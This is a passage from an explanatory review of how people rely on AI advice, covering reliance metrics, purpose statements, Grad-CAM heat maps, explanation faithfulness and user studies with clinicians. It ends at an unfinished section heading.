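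- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where her first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her right answer, out of those where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Both scores describe what people do after seeing the advice, so they measure compliance in the newer sense, despite their names. Here is an invented example with 100 photographs.

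| Her first answer | The label | Photographs | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

The nurse corrected 12 of the 20 errors on which she received good advice, so her relative AI reliance is .60. She kept 12 of the 15 right answers on which she received bad advice, so her relative self-reliance is .80. Alone, she was right on 75 photographs and the software was right on 80, but with its advice she was right on 84. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases like this, where the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

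The usual measures would show that she ended up with the software's answer on 72 of the 80 photographs it labelled correctly, or 90%. Those 72 include 60 photographs on which she needed no help. The switch ratio would show that she changed her answer in 15 of 35 disagreements, without distinguishing the 12 good changes from the 3 bad ones.

The two scores are most informative together. Someone who switches at random in 40% of disagreements scores .40 and .60, and any other rate of random switching also gives scores that add up to 1. The nurse's scores add up to 1.40, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent. An explanation that only makes advice more persuasive would raise the first score and lower the second by about as much.

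Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed data from 199. Each participant judged each of 16 reviews before and after seeing an AI's advice. Half of the participants also saw the words that most influenced the AI's output. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong.

| | Without highlighted words | With highlighted words |
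|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Change in accuracy after advice | −1.6 points | +2.5 points |
| Trust rating (out of 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline (p = .05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. The researchers interpret the 71.9% as a sign that participants without explanations could tell when advice was wrong. But those participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they could barely distinguish the two. They kept most of their right answers because they rarely changed any answer.

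There is better evidence that the highlighted words helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Accuracy changed more favourably in the group that saw them (p = .02), and following more advice indiscriminately can't explain this, because it would have pulled accuracy towards the AI's 50%. But the benefit was small. Participants were not significantly more accurate with advice than alone, so they did not achieve appropriate reliance as the researchers defined it.

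Scores like these need many cases. Participants were right a little over half the time on their own, so each had only about four reviews on which good advice could correct an error and about four on which bad advice could mislead them. One changed answer could move a person's score by 25 points. The problem is worse for experts, who make fewer errors for the advice to correct.

### What a clean comparison needs

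Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) surveyed attempts to match people's trust to what a system can do. They found that the way researchers measured this match often limited what they could conclude about their interventions.

To test whether an explanation affects reliance and compliance differently, researchers could have everyone answer alone first. One group would then choose whether to hand the case to the AI before seeing its answer, and the other would see the answer and decide whether to switch. The first answers would give both groups the same baseline. Researchers could then calculate the two scores for delegation as well, by counting how often people hand over cases that they got wrong and the AI gets right, and how often they keep cases that they got right and the AI gets wrong. A person who ignores the AI would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second in either group. People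 who choose whether to delegate would probably still score lower than people who see the answer, even with the same trust in the AI, because they have less information.

Both groups also need the same experience of the AI. After each choice, people in the delegation group should see the AI's answer and attention map, even if they decided the case themselves. Otherwise they would see fewer maps than the compliance group, which might by itself explain a weaker effect of maps on reliance. Since the compliance group sees each map before choosing, researchers could leave the maps out of some later cases. Any effect that remained in those cases would come from what people had learned from earlier maps.

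Feedback matters for the same reason. In the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 39 studies gave feedback immediately and only six delayed it. If the nurse accepts a label and learns that she was right, she also learns that the label was right. If she keeps a photograph and never sees the label, she learns nothing about the software from the same feedback. Researchers should therefore give both groups the same feedback on the same cases, or withhold it until the end, as Schemmer and colleagues did after two training reviews. Withholding feedback is better for isolating the effect of an explanation, because people who can count the AI's errors need explanations less. It is also closer to medical practice, where the outcome of a decision may take weeks or months to appear.

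Because people answer first, this design removes one of the main reasons to delegate. A busy nurse, for example, hands photographs over to the AI so that she doesn't have to read them. To study that kind of reliance, researchers would have to let people delegate without answering first and estimate the baseline from a separate set of similar photographs that the same people label without help.

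## What does a statement of purpose tell the user, and does it build trust?

The nurse at the retina clinic can base her trust on how well the software does, on how it works, or on what its makers built it for. Lee and See call these bases performance, process and purpose, and credit them to a 1992 paper by Lee and Moray. The makers could put a sentence about each on her screen:

- Performance: "In tests, this software labelled 92 of 100 photographs correctly."
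- Process: "This software measures bleeding and swelling in the retina."
- Purpose: "This software screens retinal photographs for signs of diabetes."

Lee and See match each basis with a counterpart in trust between people: performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence. A patient may trust a surgeon because her operations go well (ability), because she keeps to principles the patient accepts (integrity), or because she wants the patient to recover (benevolence).

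Purpose, as they describe it, includes scope (whether people use the system for the job its designers had in mind) and motive (whether the system seems meant to serve the user's interests). The example sentence states the scope, but the nurse has to guess the motive. The makers may have cared most about finding disease, or about saving clinics the cost of referrals.

According to work that Lee and See cite, trust in close relationships depends at first on whether the other person is predictable, and only later on faith in their motives. Zuboff saw a similar progression in workers adapting to new technology, who began with trial and error, came to understand the machine, and ended with a leap of faith. A purpose statement reverses this order, because a nurse reads it on her first day, before she has used the software.

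Lee and See argue that people reason from one basis of trust to another, in both directions. The nurse may still infer from the purpose that the designers chose a suitable method, and from the method that the labels are usually right. Either inference can be wrong, because designers with a sensible goal may choose a poor method or train a good one on the wrong photographs.

Lee and See expect trust to suffer when what a user has inferred about a system conflicts with what she observes, so her trust could fall if the labels turn out to be bad. They cite a finding that trust falls especially far when a manager's actions contradict his stated intentions. But they also cite evidence that trust is less fragile when it rests on someone's motives than when it rests on reliability alone. Both findings come from trust between people. If they apply to software that makes mistakes, the first suggests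 that a purpose statement would increase the loss of trust, and the second suggests that it would reduce it.

### What counts as a purpose statement?

A purpose statement is easy to confuse with other short texts that might appear on the same screen. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would make each one false.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose statement | "This software screens retinal photographs for signs of diabetes." | The makers designed it for some other job |
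| Reason for one output | "The label is 'diseased' because of bleeding near the centre." | Something else in the photograph led to the label |
| Description of the method | "This software measures bleeding and swelling in the retina." | It works in some other way |
| Claim of good intentions | "We built this software to put patients first." | The makers put something else first |
| Accuracy figure | "In tests, this software labelled 92 of 100 photographs correctly." | It got a different number right |

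Only the accuracy figure directly measures how often the software is right. The purpose statement would still be true if the software mislabelled half the photographs. The reason for one output is the only text in the table that changes with the photograph, as an attention map does.

Real statements often mix these kinds. Maehigashi and colleagues displayed each AI's purpose at the bottom of the screen throughout the task. One AI's purpose was "to screen for obesity based on body shape for healthcare counseling", and the other's was "to detect a state of fatigue based on expressions of drowsiness for healthcare counseling". The words "based on body shape" partly describe the method, and "for healthcare counseling" hints at good intentions.

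Participants who did not see the purpose statement still had to judge whether each body was normal or obese, or whether each face was awake or drowsy, so they almost certainly knew what the AI was for. The statement mainly added a link to healthcare counselling, so any effect it had may have come from that link more than from the goal itself.

### The argument from theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict what others do by attributing goals, beliefs and intentions to them. Maehigashi and colleagues use the idea to predict that a purpose statement will raise trust, and cite a 2022 paper by Akula and colleagues in support. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

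1. People make sense of others partly by working out their goals.
2. People treat AI systems in the same way.
3. A purpose statement gives people the system's goal, so they understand the system better.
4. People who understand a system better trust it more.

If all four are true, a purpose statement should raise trust. Maehigashi and colleagues expected it to raise both cognitive trust, the belief that the AI is competent and dependable, and emotional trust, feeling secure in depending on it.

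The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is evidence for the second from online shopping. In a laboratory experiment, Benbasat and Wang (2005, *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*) found that consumers treated product-recommendation software as a "social actor" and saw benevolence and integrity in it. But a shopping agent responds to its user's needs and preferences, and people may be less inclined to see a mind behind a program that prints one of two labels. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a paper on people who work alongside autonomous machines, also reports the doubt that automation has no intentions, so someone who calls it benevolent is judging its designer.

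The third premise depends on how much the user already knows. A nurse who has spent a week labelling retinal photographs learns almost nothing from a statement that the software labels them. Akula and colleagues built CX-ToM, which explains an image classifier through a dialogue with the user. A fixed statement of purpose might not improve people's understanding even if such a dialogue does.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Understanding a goal can lower trust if the user doesn't share it, as when a shopper learns that an agent's job is to clear old stock. Lower trust can be useful. If the nurse learns that the makers designed the software for screening, she may stop treating its labels as diagnoses. To conclude that knowing the goal raises trust, the argument also needs the premise that the user approves of the goal and believes the system can achieve it.

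### Does a stated goal say anything about competence?

Taken at face value, a purpose statement is no evidence that the software works. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is poor. If good and poor products all carry a purpose statement, reading one should leave her at 70%. The statement should change her mind only if good products are more likely to carry it. Say that 90% of good products and 60% of poor ones have a precise statement of what they are for, perhaps because careful companies write careful documentation. By Bayes's theorem, the chance that hers is good is then

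(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.78.

The statement of purpose should raise the user's trust a little, but only because it shows that the makers took some trouble over writing it. The evidence would not justify a larger rise. (The figures are invented.)

The statement is more useful for telling the user which cases the software was designed for. Imagine 100 patients, of whom 80 have diabetes and 20 came for another reason. The software was designed for patients with diabetes and is right on 90% of them, but on only 50% of the others. The nurse alone is right on 75% of both groups. If she follows every label, she gets 72 + 10 = 82 patients right. If a purpose statement leads her to follow the labels only for patients with diabetes and to read the other photographs herself, she uses the software less but gets 72 + 15 = 87 right.

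Lee and See call this functional specificity, which is high when a person's trust matches what each function of a system can do. People seem able to use such information when they have enough of it. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which some participants learned during training how well a robot teammate worked in different environments, including which materials impaired it. These participants were more likely to rely on the robot appropriately, and more likely to agree with it where none of those materials were present. But they learned when the robot would perform well, which goes beyond what it was for.

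Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers (the organisations that use the systems) instructions covering each system's intended purpose, as well as its accuracy and known limitations. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that high-risk duties have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

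### Experiments on shared goals

If a goal raises trust only when the user approves of it, people who share a machine's goal should trust it more than people who don't. Verberne, Ham and Midden (2012) tested this in *Trusting Automation Technology for Safer Roads* with adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed. Their 61 participants ranked three driving goals (comfort, energy efficiency and speed) by importance, then read descriptions of three cruise-control systems. About half read about systems that ranked the goals exactly as they had. The rest read about systems with the reverse ranking, so someone who cared most about speed read about systems that put speed last.

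Participants whose goals matched the systems' goals rated the systems as more trustworthy, at 4.40 out of 7 against 3.95, and more acceptable, at 0.58 against −0.10 on a scale from −2 to 2. The acceptability result is fairly clear (p < .01). The trust result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, p would be about .07. The trust result does agree with an earlier experiment by the same group. Safety was among the goals in that experiment, so participants might just have preferred safe systems to unsafe ones. The researchers left safety out of the second experiment to exclude this explanation.

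Trust also varied with what the system did. Participants most trusted the system that only advised the driver when to brake and accelerate (4.78), followed by one that took over the pedals and told the driver what it was doing (4.10), and one that took over without telling the driver anything (3.65). Between the two systems that took over, trust was 0.45 points higher when the driver was told what the car was doing, the same as the difference between shared and reversed goals.

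Every participant read what the systems' goals were, so the experiment compares a welcome goal with an unwelcome one. Without a group that read about no goal, it can't show whether stating a goal builds trust. The whole difference could come from distrust of systems with the wrong priorities, which would be reasonable, since a car that puts speed first is a poor choice for a driver who wants comfort, however well it works. At the retina clinic, the nurse and the makers both want to find disease, so a purpose statement would seldom reveal such a conflict.

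### Experiments on reasons and intentions

Customers have more reason to wonder whether shopping software serves them or the seller. Wang and Benbasat (2007), in *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce*, built an agent that recommended products to fit a customer's needs. In a laboratory experiment, they tested how three types of explanation affected users' belief in the agent's competence, benevolence and integrity. "How" explanations raised belief in its competence and benevolence, "why" explanations raised belief in its benevolence only, and explanations of trade-offs raised belief in its integrity.

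Giving reasons made people think better of the agent's motives, as Lee and See's match between purpose and benevolence would suggest, but there was no reported gain in how competent they thought it was. However, "why" explanations are only roughly equivalent to a purpose statement. In the older expert systems from which the term comes, they tell the user why the program is asking a particular question, which is the purpose of one step rather than of the whole system.

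The distinction between competence and benevolence matters when choosing a questionnaire. Maehigashi and colleagues measured cognitive trust by asking participants how well eight words fitted the AI: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent, competent, skilled, capable and meticulous. None of these words is about good will, so if a purpose statement works as "why" explanations did, the ratings could miss its main effect.

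People have more reason to ask about a robot's motives when it is armed. In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), 320 participants watched a video of a robot guard checking three visitors' credentials and using a non-lethal weapon on one of them. The researchers varied whether the robot was reliable and which of four social intentions it was said to have, making eight versions with about 40 people in each. Reliability affected both how trustworthy the robot seemed and how willing participants were to make themselves vulnerable to it. The study reported an effect of stated intent only on trustworthiness. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes research on robots' stated intent in which people who read that a robot would sacrifice itself for others believed more in its benevolence and integrity than those who read of other intentions.

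In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) did find that 340 online participants trusted a security robot more when its description gave it benevolent intentions than when it was out to protect itself. In several cases, the effect of the stated intention depended on how much authority the robot had to decide for itself. The researchers suggest that intent may matter most when a robot has discretion over whether to act on it. Retina software has almost no discretion and can't choose between the patient's interests and its own, so a statement of its good intentions may affect trust less than these experiments suggest. Self-protection is also an unattractive motive in a guard, and the comparison doesn't show how much participants would have trusted a robot with no stated motive.

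### From ratings to behaviour

These experiments on goals, reasons and intentions measured how people rated machines, and most participants had only read about the machine or watched it on video. They did not measure whether people handed a decision to a machine or accepted its answer. Wang's 2005 thesis, *Design of trustworthy online recommendation agents*, comes closer to measuring this. Trust in a shopping agent was associated with a stronger intention to adopt it, both directly and because people who trusted the agent found it more useful. But intending to adopt software is different from deciding to follow a particular recommendation.

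Studies that measure behaviour have usually varied something other than purpose. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Participants depended on the swarm more when their trust came mainly from its reliability than when it came from transparency about how the swarm worked. Transparency instead helped participants make more correct rejections. If the same holds for purpose, a purpose statement will influence use less than a week of good or bad labels from the system.

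Some evidence connects beliefs about purpose with behaviour. Chancey and Handley found that purpose-based trust partly mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance when the risk was high. However, they varied the alarm's errors, not its stated purpose. Participants apparently inferred the purpose from the errors, which Lee and See's account allows.

### Before and after the answer

There are reasons to expect a purpose statement to affect reliance more than compliance, and reasons to expect the opposite. One reason to expect a larger effect on reliance is that when the nurse decides whether to delegate a photograph, she can judge the software only by her general opinion of it, so a statement about the software in general could influence her a lot. Once the label is on the screen, she can compare it with her own reading, so the statement should influence her less.

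Over many photographs, however, a nurse who always sees the label can find out whether the software does what its makers built it to do, while one who keeps most photographs for herself can't. Maehigashi and colleagues use this difference to explain why their statement raised trust among people judging the AI's answers on an easier task and lowered it among people choosing whether to delegate on a harder one. They cite Kayande and colleagues, who found that people think better of a system when they can easily get information about its performance. Maehigashi and colleagues suggest that people without that information may come to doubt the stated purpose or find it hard to interpret.

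Unseen performance can't by itself explain why people with the purpose statement trusted the AI less, because people who delegated without the statement saw just as little of the AI's performance. The statement must also have had an effect, perhaps by making people wonder whether the AI was any good at the job when the others did not. Researchers could test this by showing half of the people in each group the AI's answers even to the cases they kept for themselves. If the doubt comes from unseen performance, the statement should lower trust only among those who don't see those answers.

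## What does an attention map show, and can people use it?

Unlike a purpose statement, an attention map might help the nurse at the retina clinic catch a wrong label, depending partly on how the software makes the map.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), now the most common way to make these maps. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of such maps and found that 57% used Grad-CAM.

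### How Grad-CAM makes a map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, a common type of image classifier. Such a network passes a picture through a series of layers, each with many filters. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. The network combines the last feature maps into one score for each class, such as "healthy" and "diseased", and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

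Selvaraju and colleagues use the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Its filters tend to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and its grids still record where in the picture those things are. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a class, usually the one on the label, and take its score, *y*.
2. For each cell of each feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how fast *y* would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
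3. Average the gradients over each feature map to get the map's weight. The weight is positive if the filter's pattern counts towards the class and negative if it counts against it.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, and add the results cell by cell.
5. Set all negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the picture and lay it on top as colours.

In symbols, let *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the number in row *i* and column *j* of feature map *k*, and let *Z* be the number of cells in each map. The weight of map *k* is

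*α*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

and the value of each cell in the finished grid is

*L*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, Σₖ *α*ₖ*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)).

Suppose there are only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. Written row by row, the first is [1, 0; 0, 2] and the second is [0, 3; 1, 0]. Say the gradients for the first are [0.8, 0.2; 0.4, 0.6], which average 0.5, and those for the second are [−0.1, −0.4; −0.3, 0], which average −0.2. The weighted maps are then [0.5, 0; 0, 1.0] and [0, −0.6; −0.2, 0]. They add up to [0.5, −0.6; −0.2, 1.0], and setting the negative cells to zero leaves

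[0.5, 0; 0, 1.0].

The bottom right of the picture will be brightest, the top left will be about half as bright, and the other two corners will have no colour.

Grad-CAM maps are different from the attention weights of a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots and many recent image classifiers. A transformer calculates attention weights as it processes its input, and they set how much each word or image patch draws on the others. A Grad-CAM map plays no part in producing the label, because the software calculates it afterwards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) notes that some researchers regarded attention mechanisms as interpretable by design until several papers in 2019 cast doubt on this. Those doubts don't automatically apply to Grad-CAM, but using the word "attention" for both can cause confusion. For example, *Attention cannot be an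 Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and four other kinds of heat map, but no transformer weights.

### What the map leaves out

Step 5 discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues include this step because negative regions probably belong to other classes, and without it the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object in question. But a user can't tell a region that counted against the label from one that didn't count at all. In the example, the top-right corner has no colour, even though it counted against the class (−0.6) more than the top-left corner counted for it (0.5). A nurse who wants to see the evidence for "healthy" on a photograph labelled "diseased" needs a second map, made from the score for "healthy".

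A map also doesn't show how strong the evidence was. If every number in the example were a hundred times smaller, the pattern would be the same, and so would the picture if the software always colours the highest cell red. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog too slightly for people to notice, but the network then gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" almost zero. The map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat. They present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust, but it also means that a well-placed map for a class is no evidence that the network gave that class more than a negligible probability.

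The maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covered about a fourteenth of the picture's width. An early sign of disease in a retina may be much smaller than one cell.

Even a sharp map would show only where the evidence was. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a map can pick out a cat without showing why the network called it a "tiger cat". They therefore combined Grad-CAM with a more detailed method to make Guided Grad-CAM, which picked out the cat's stripes and pointed ears. At the retina clinic, the nurse can see from a bright patch over a dark spot that the spot mattered. But the map could look the same whether the software used the spot's colour, its shape or its distance from something else, and even if it mistook dust on the lens for bleeding.

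### Faithful maps and plausible maps

People often confuse whether an explanation is convincing with whether it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg call the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness.

Suppose most of the diseased retinas in the software's training photographs came from one hospital, whose camera left a dark border, and the software learned to use the border. A faithful map highlights the border, which gives the nurse a reason to doubt the label. If the map is unfaithful, it might highlight some blood vessels instead, and she may accept the label because they look like a sensible basis for it, even though the software didn't use them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case,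 because the judge believes it describes the model's reasoning.

People can't check faithfulness by looking at the maps. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. Ratings of how well a map explains an answer, such as the interpretability scores Maehigashi and colleagues collected, therefore measure plausibility.

Better decisions don't prove that a map is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the classifier when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had no connection with how the classifier worked.

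If the nurse follows a label only when its map looks sensible, her accuracy is *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*), where *p* is the share of photographs the software labels correctly, and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong labels whose maps look sensible. In an invented example, the software is right on 80% of photographs. If the maps look sensible for 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, she is correct in 72% + 14% = 86% of cases. If they look sensible for 90% of both, she is correct in 72% + 2% = 74%, which is worse than following every label. Neither result depends on whether the maps are faithful. But if they aren't, she has little assurance that maps for wrong labels will still look worse after the clinic buys a new camera, and a developer trying to fix the software may look for the fault in the wrong place.

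Researchers test faithfulness by changing the input. Covering the regions that a map highlights should change the model's output, while covering only other regions should leave it about the same. In a version of this test on 2,510 images, Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of an image at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with the Grad-CAM map. The average rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions' importance in the same order and 0 would mean no relationship. This match was weak, though better than those of older methods, which scored between 0.168 and 0.220.

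The test may be partly at fault, because it assumes that each region contributes independently. Suppose the software labels a photograph "diseased" if it finds either bleeding or swelling, and a photograph contains both. Covering either one leaves the other, so the output hardly changes and neither appears to matter.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it somewhere. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. There is still no settled way to measure this. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an "open validation problem" because tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

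### Do maps help people judge pictures?

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared people who had heat maps with people who had none. On at least one measure, maps improved performance in 55% of these studies, made it worse in 30% and made no difference in 70%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study could have several results. Müller warns against reading too much into these percentages, which don't measure the size of the effects. Only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

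The results make more sense when sorted by task. In some studies, participants had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its answers or deciding whether it was biased. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for biases. Selvaraju and colleagues, for example, trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in photographs from an image search, but its accuracy fell to 82% on new photographs. The maps showed that it was using faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training photographs, and accuracy rose to 90%.

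In other studies, participants had to judge the picture, as the nurse does. Maps rarely helped, whether the pictures were easy or hard, and they usually didn't help medical experts either. Two experiments found that maps helped with simple classification, but their baselines were random guessing or randomly chosen parts of the image.

Maps helped people judging the AI mostly when the AI was wrong, but they helped people judging the picture only when the AI was right. The nurse needs a map most when the label is wrong, yet the results for judging pictures suggest that maps can raise *a*, the share of right labels she follows, without lowering *b*, the share of wrong labels she follows.

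In several experiments, maps probably raised *b*. Müller cites work by Nguyen and colleagues and by Stock and Cisse in which people with maps agreed with incorrect predictions. Sayres and colleagues found that maps improved medical experts' accuracy when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in normal images. In a study by Cau and colleagues, maps made people agree more with the AI's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones.

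The two kinds of task overlap, though. Müller classed deciding whether a word fits part of an image as judging the picture, and deciding whether to accept an AI's label as judging the AI, yet she admits that the two decisions have the same structure. Accepting or rejecting a label requires some judgment of both the picture and the AI, so the pattern is only a rough guide to how maps affect compliance.

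When Chu and colleagues asked people to guess the ages of faces, participants surprisingly did about as well with distorted attention maps as with normal ones. They may have ignored the maps, since knowing that the AI used the skin around someone's eyes doesn't tell you how old the person is. Good maps can even cause problems. In an experiment by Maehigashi's group, well-placed maps that were easy to interpret led participants to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

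Müller explains the mixed results by proposing that maps help when the hard part of a task is knowing where to look. Colin and colleagues ran three experiments in which people had to predict a classifier's answers. Maps helped people predict a biased classifier's answers and learn how a classifier told two similar kinds of leaf apart. Maps did not help with a classifier that often confused two similar species of fox, probably because they looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong. A nurse who sees nearly identical maps for right and wrong labels would also struggle to tell from the maps which labels are wrong.

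If this explanation is right, heat maps could still help in the retina clinic, where the hard part may be finding a tiny bleed. Research on baggage screening and similar jobs has consistently found that correctly placed highlights help people find targets, although misplaced ones can make them miss things. Müller could not check whether this holds for AI heat maps. She had to exclude the target-detection studies because they didn't separate the benefit of the maps from the benefit of the AI's answers.

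Adding information about what the AI recognised in a highlighted region may help. In all the studies that tried this, for example by showing similar images next to the map, people did better than with a map alone. In many of these studies, researchers were testing their own new method, so the comparison may have favoured it. But in their more recent review, Abramson and colleagues report that giving people several types of explanation at once increased their mental load.

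### What clinicians do with maps

In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) studied 12 UK radiographers who write diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 sets of X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. They gave their own diagnosis, then saw Grad-CAM maps and finally the AI's label, "pathology" or "no pathology".

The radiographers compared the maps with the places where they had seen a problem themselves. In 144 judgements, they fully agreed with the map 32 times (22.2%), partly agreed 46 times (31.9%) and disagreed 66 times (45.8%). Several radiographers judged the same maps and did not always agree with each other, so the last figure doesn't mean that 45.8% of the maps were wrong.

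The radiographers agreed with the AI's labels much more than with its maps. Their majority diagnosis matched the AI's on 26 of 30 sets of X-rays. So the AI often seems to have given what they considered the right label with a map in the wrong place. The network may have used something other than the injury, or the map may have been a poor record of what the network used. We can't tell which from the radiographers' judgements, because they compared the map with a person's reading of the X-rays, not with what the network used. The researchers also had no independent diagnosis, so they treated the majority view as the truth.

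Radiographers who agreed more with a map also reported more trust in the AI. Kendall's tau was about 0.52 for agreement with the maps and 0.31 for agreement with the labels, ignoring the sign, which depends on how the researchers coded agreement. People who already trusted the AI may have agreed with its maps more readily, so the correlation doesn't show that better maps would raise trust.

Participants rarely said the AI's feedback would change their diagnosis. Of their 216 answers, 2 were yes, 35 were maybe and 179 were no. Their willingness to change was unrelated to how much they trusted the AI. However, the AI agreed with them on most cases, so they seldom had a reason to change their minds. They also reported only what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

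*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. In this experiment, ten experienced radiologists staged lung cancers, which means classifying how far they have spread. They first staged each case alone, then saw a recommendation that appeared to come from an AI, and then saw an explanation. They could revise their answer after the recommendation and again after the explanation. Each radiologist saw three cases, one with a heat map, one with a plot of features and one with a decision tree.

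All ten radiologists said they would be more likely to adopt an AI with heat maps than one that gave no explanation, and six preferred heat maps to the other two types of explanation. But across all the cases, only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation, and that explanation was a feature plot. The heat maps affected radiologists' confidence in their staging only when the radiologists disagreed with the recommendation.

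This experiment used no AI. The researchers made up the recommendations and explanations from real radiology reports, and a consultant checked them, so that technical errors would not distort the comparison. The heat maps were therefore about as plausible as an expert could make them, but there was no model for them to be faithful to. The experiment shows that radiologists like such maps, but it is not evidence that they would like the ones Grad-CAM produces. The radiologists also never worked through a whole case without explanations, so they had to imagine what that would be like. To test whether radiologists found the maps useful, the researchers compared their ratings with 1, the lowest score on the scale, which made the test easy to pass. The median rating was 3.5 out of 5.

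### What people learn from earlier maps

In both of these experiments, clinicians saw the map before making their final decision, but a nurse deciding whether to delegate a photograph can only use maps from earlier cases. The tasks in Müller's review include predicting an AI's answers, agreeing with them and classifying images with its help, but the review has no category for handing a case to an AI before seeing its answer.

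Akula and Zhu's experiment comes close, because it tested whether people could tell when a classifier would be right. They divided 180 psychology students into nine groups and had them get to know a network that identified birds. Five groups saw different kinds of heat map with its answers, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw no explanation. The researchers then calculated two scores:

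- Justified positive trust is the share of images the network got right that the person expected it to get right.
- Justified negative trust is the share of images the network got wrong that the person expected it to get wrong.

Akula and Zhu call the combination of the two "reliance", although it measures how well people predict the network's performance, not whether they delegate anything to it. Being able to predict performance is still useful when deciding whether to delegate. A nurse with high scores on both could give the software the photographs it will get right and keep the others for herself.

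The heat-map groups did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation on either score or on the combination. Two other types of explanation did better than heat maps: those showing which concepts mattered, such as stripes for a zebra, and those showing what would have to change for the network to give a different answer. Akula and Zhu conclude that attention "cannot be used as an explanation", which is more than the experiment supports. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Akula and Zhu don't report the scores themselves.

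Students also disliked the maps, rating Grad-CAM 1.7 for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 9, against 7.4 for concept-based explanations. The radiologists in Baskerville and colleagues' study were far more positive, but they knew what to look for in a scan and saw maps based on expert reports. The students had to interpret real Grad-CAM maps of unfamiliar birds.

An early test by Selvaraju and colleagues seems to contradict Akula and Zhu, but Grad-CAM added little to its result. Selvaraju's team showed 54 online workers explanations from two networks, one more accurate than the other, for images that both had classified correctly. With Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a more detailed method, the workers rated the more accurate network as more reliable, by 1.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The detailed method alone scored 1.00. When Akula and Zhu ran a similar test with three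 networks, none of the five kinds of heat map did better than no explanation.

People seem able to learn about the pictures themselves from maps. Müller found consistent benefits when researchers used maps as feedback to teach people to distinguish similar categories. Participants who had seen maps during training were more accurate in a later test. If the nurse learns from the maps where to look for early signs of disease, she will read photographs better on her own and have less reason to delegate them. Good maps could therefore reduce her reliance on the software without reducing her trust in it.

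## How does a structural equation model connect explanations, trust and use?

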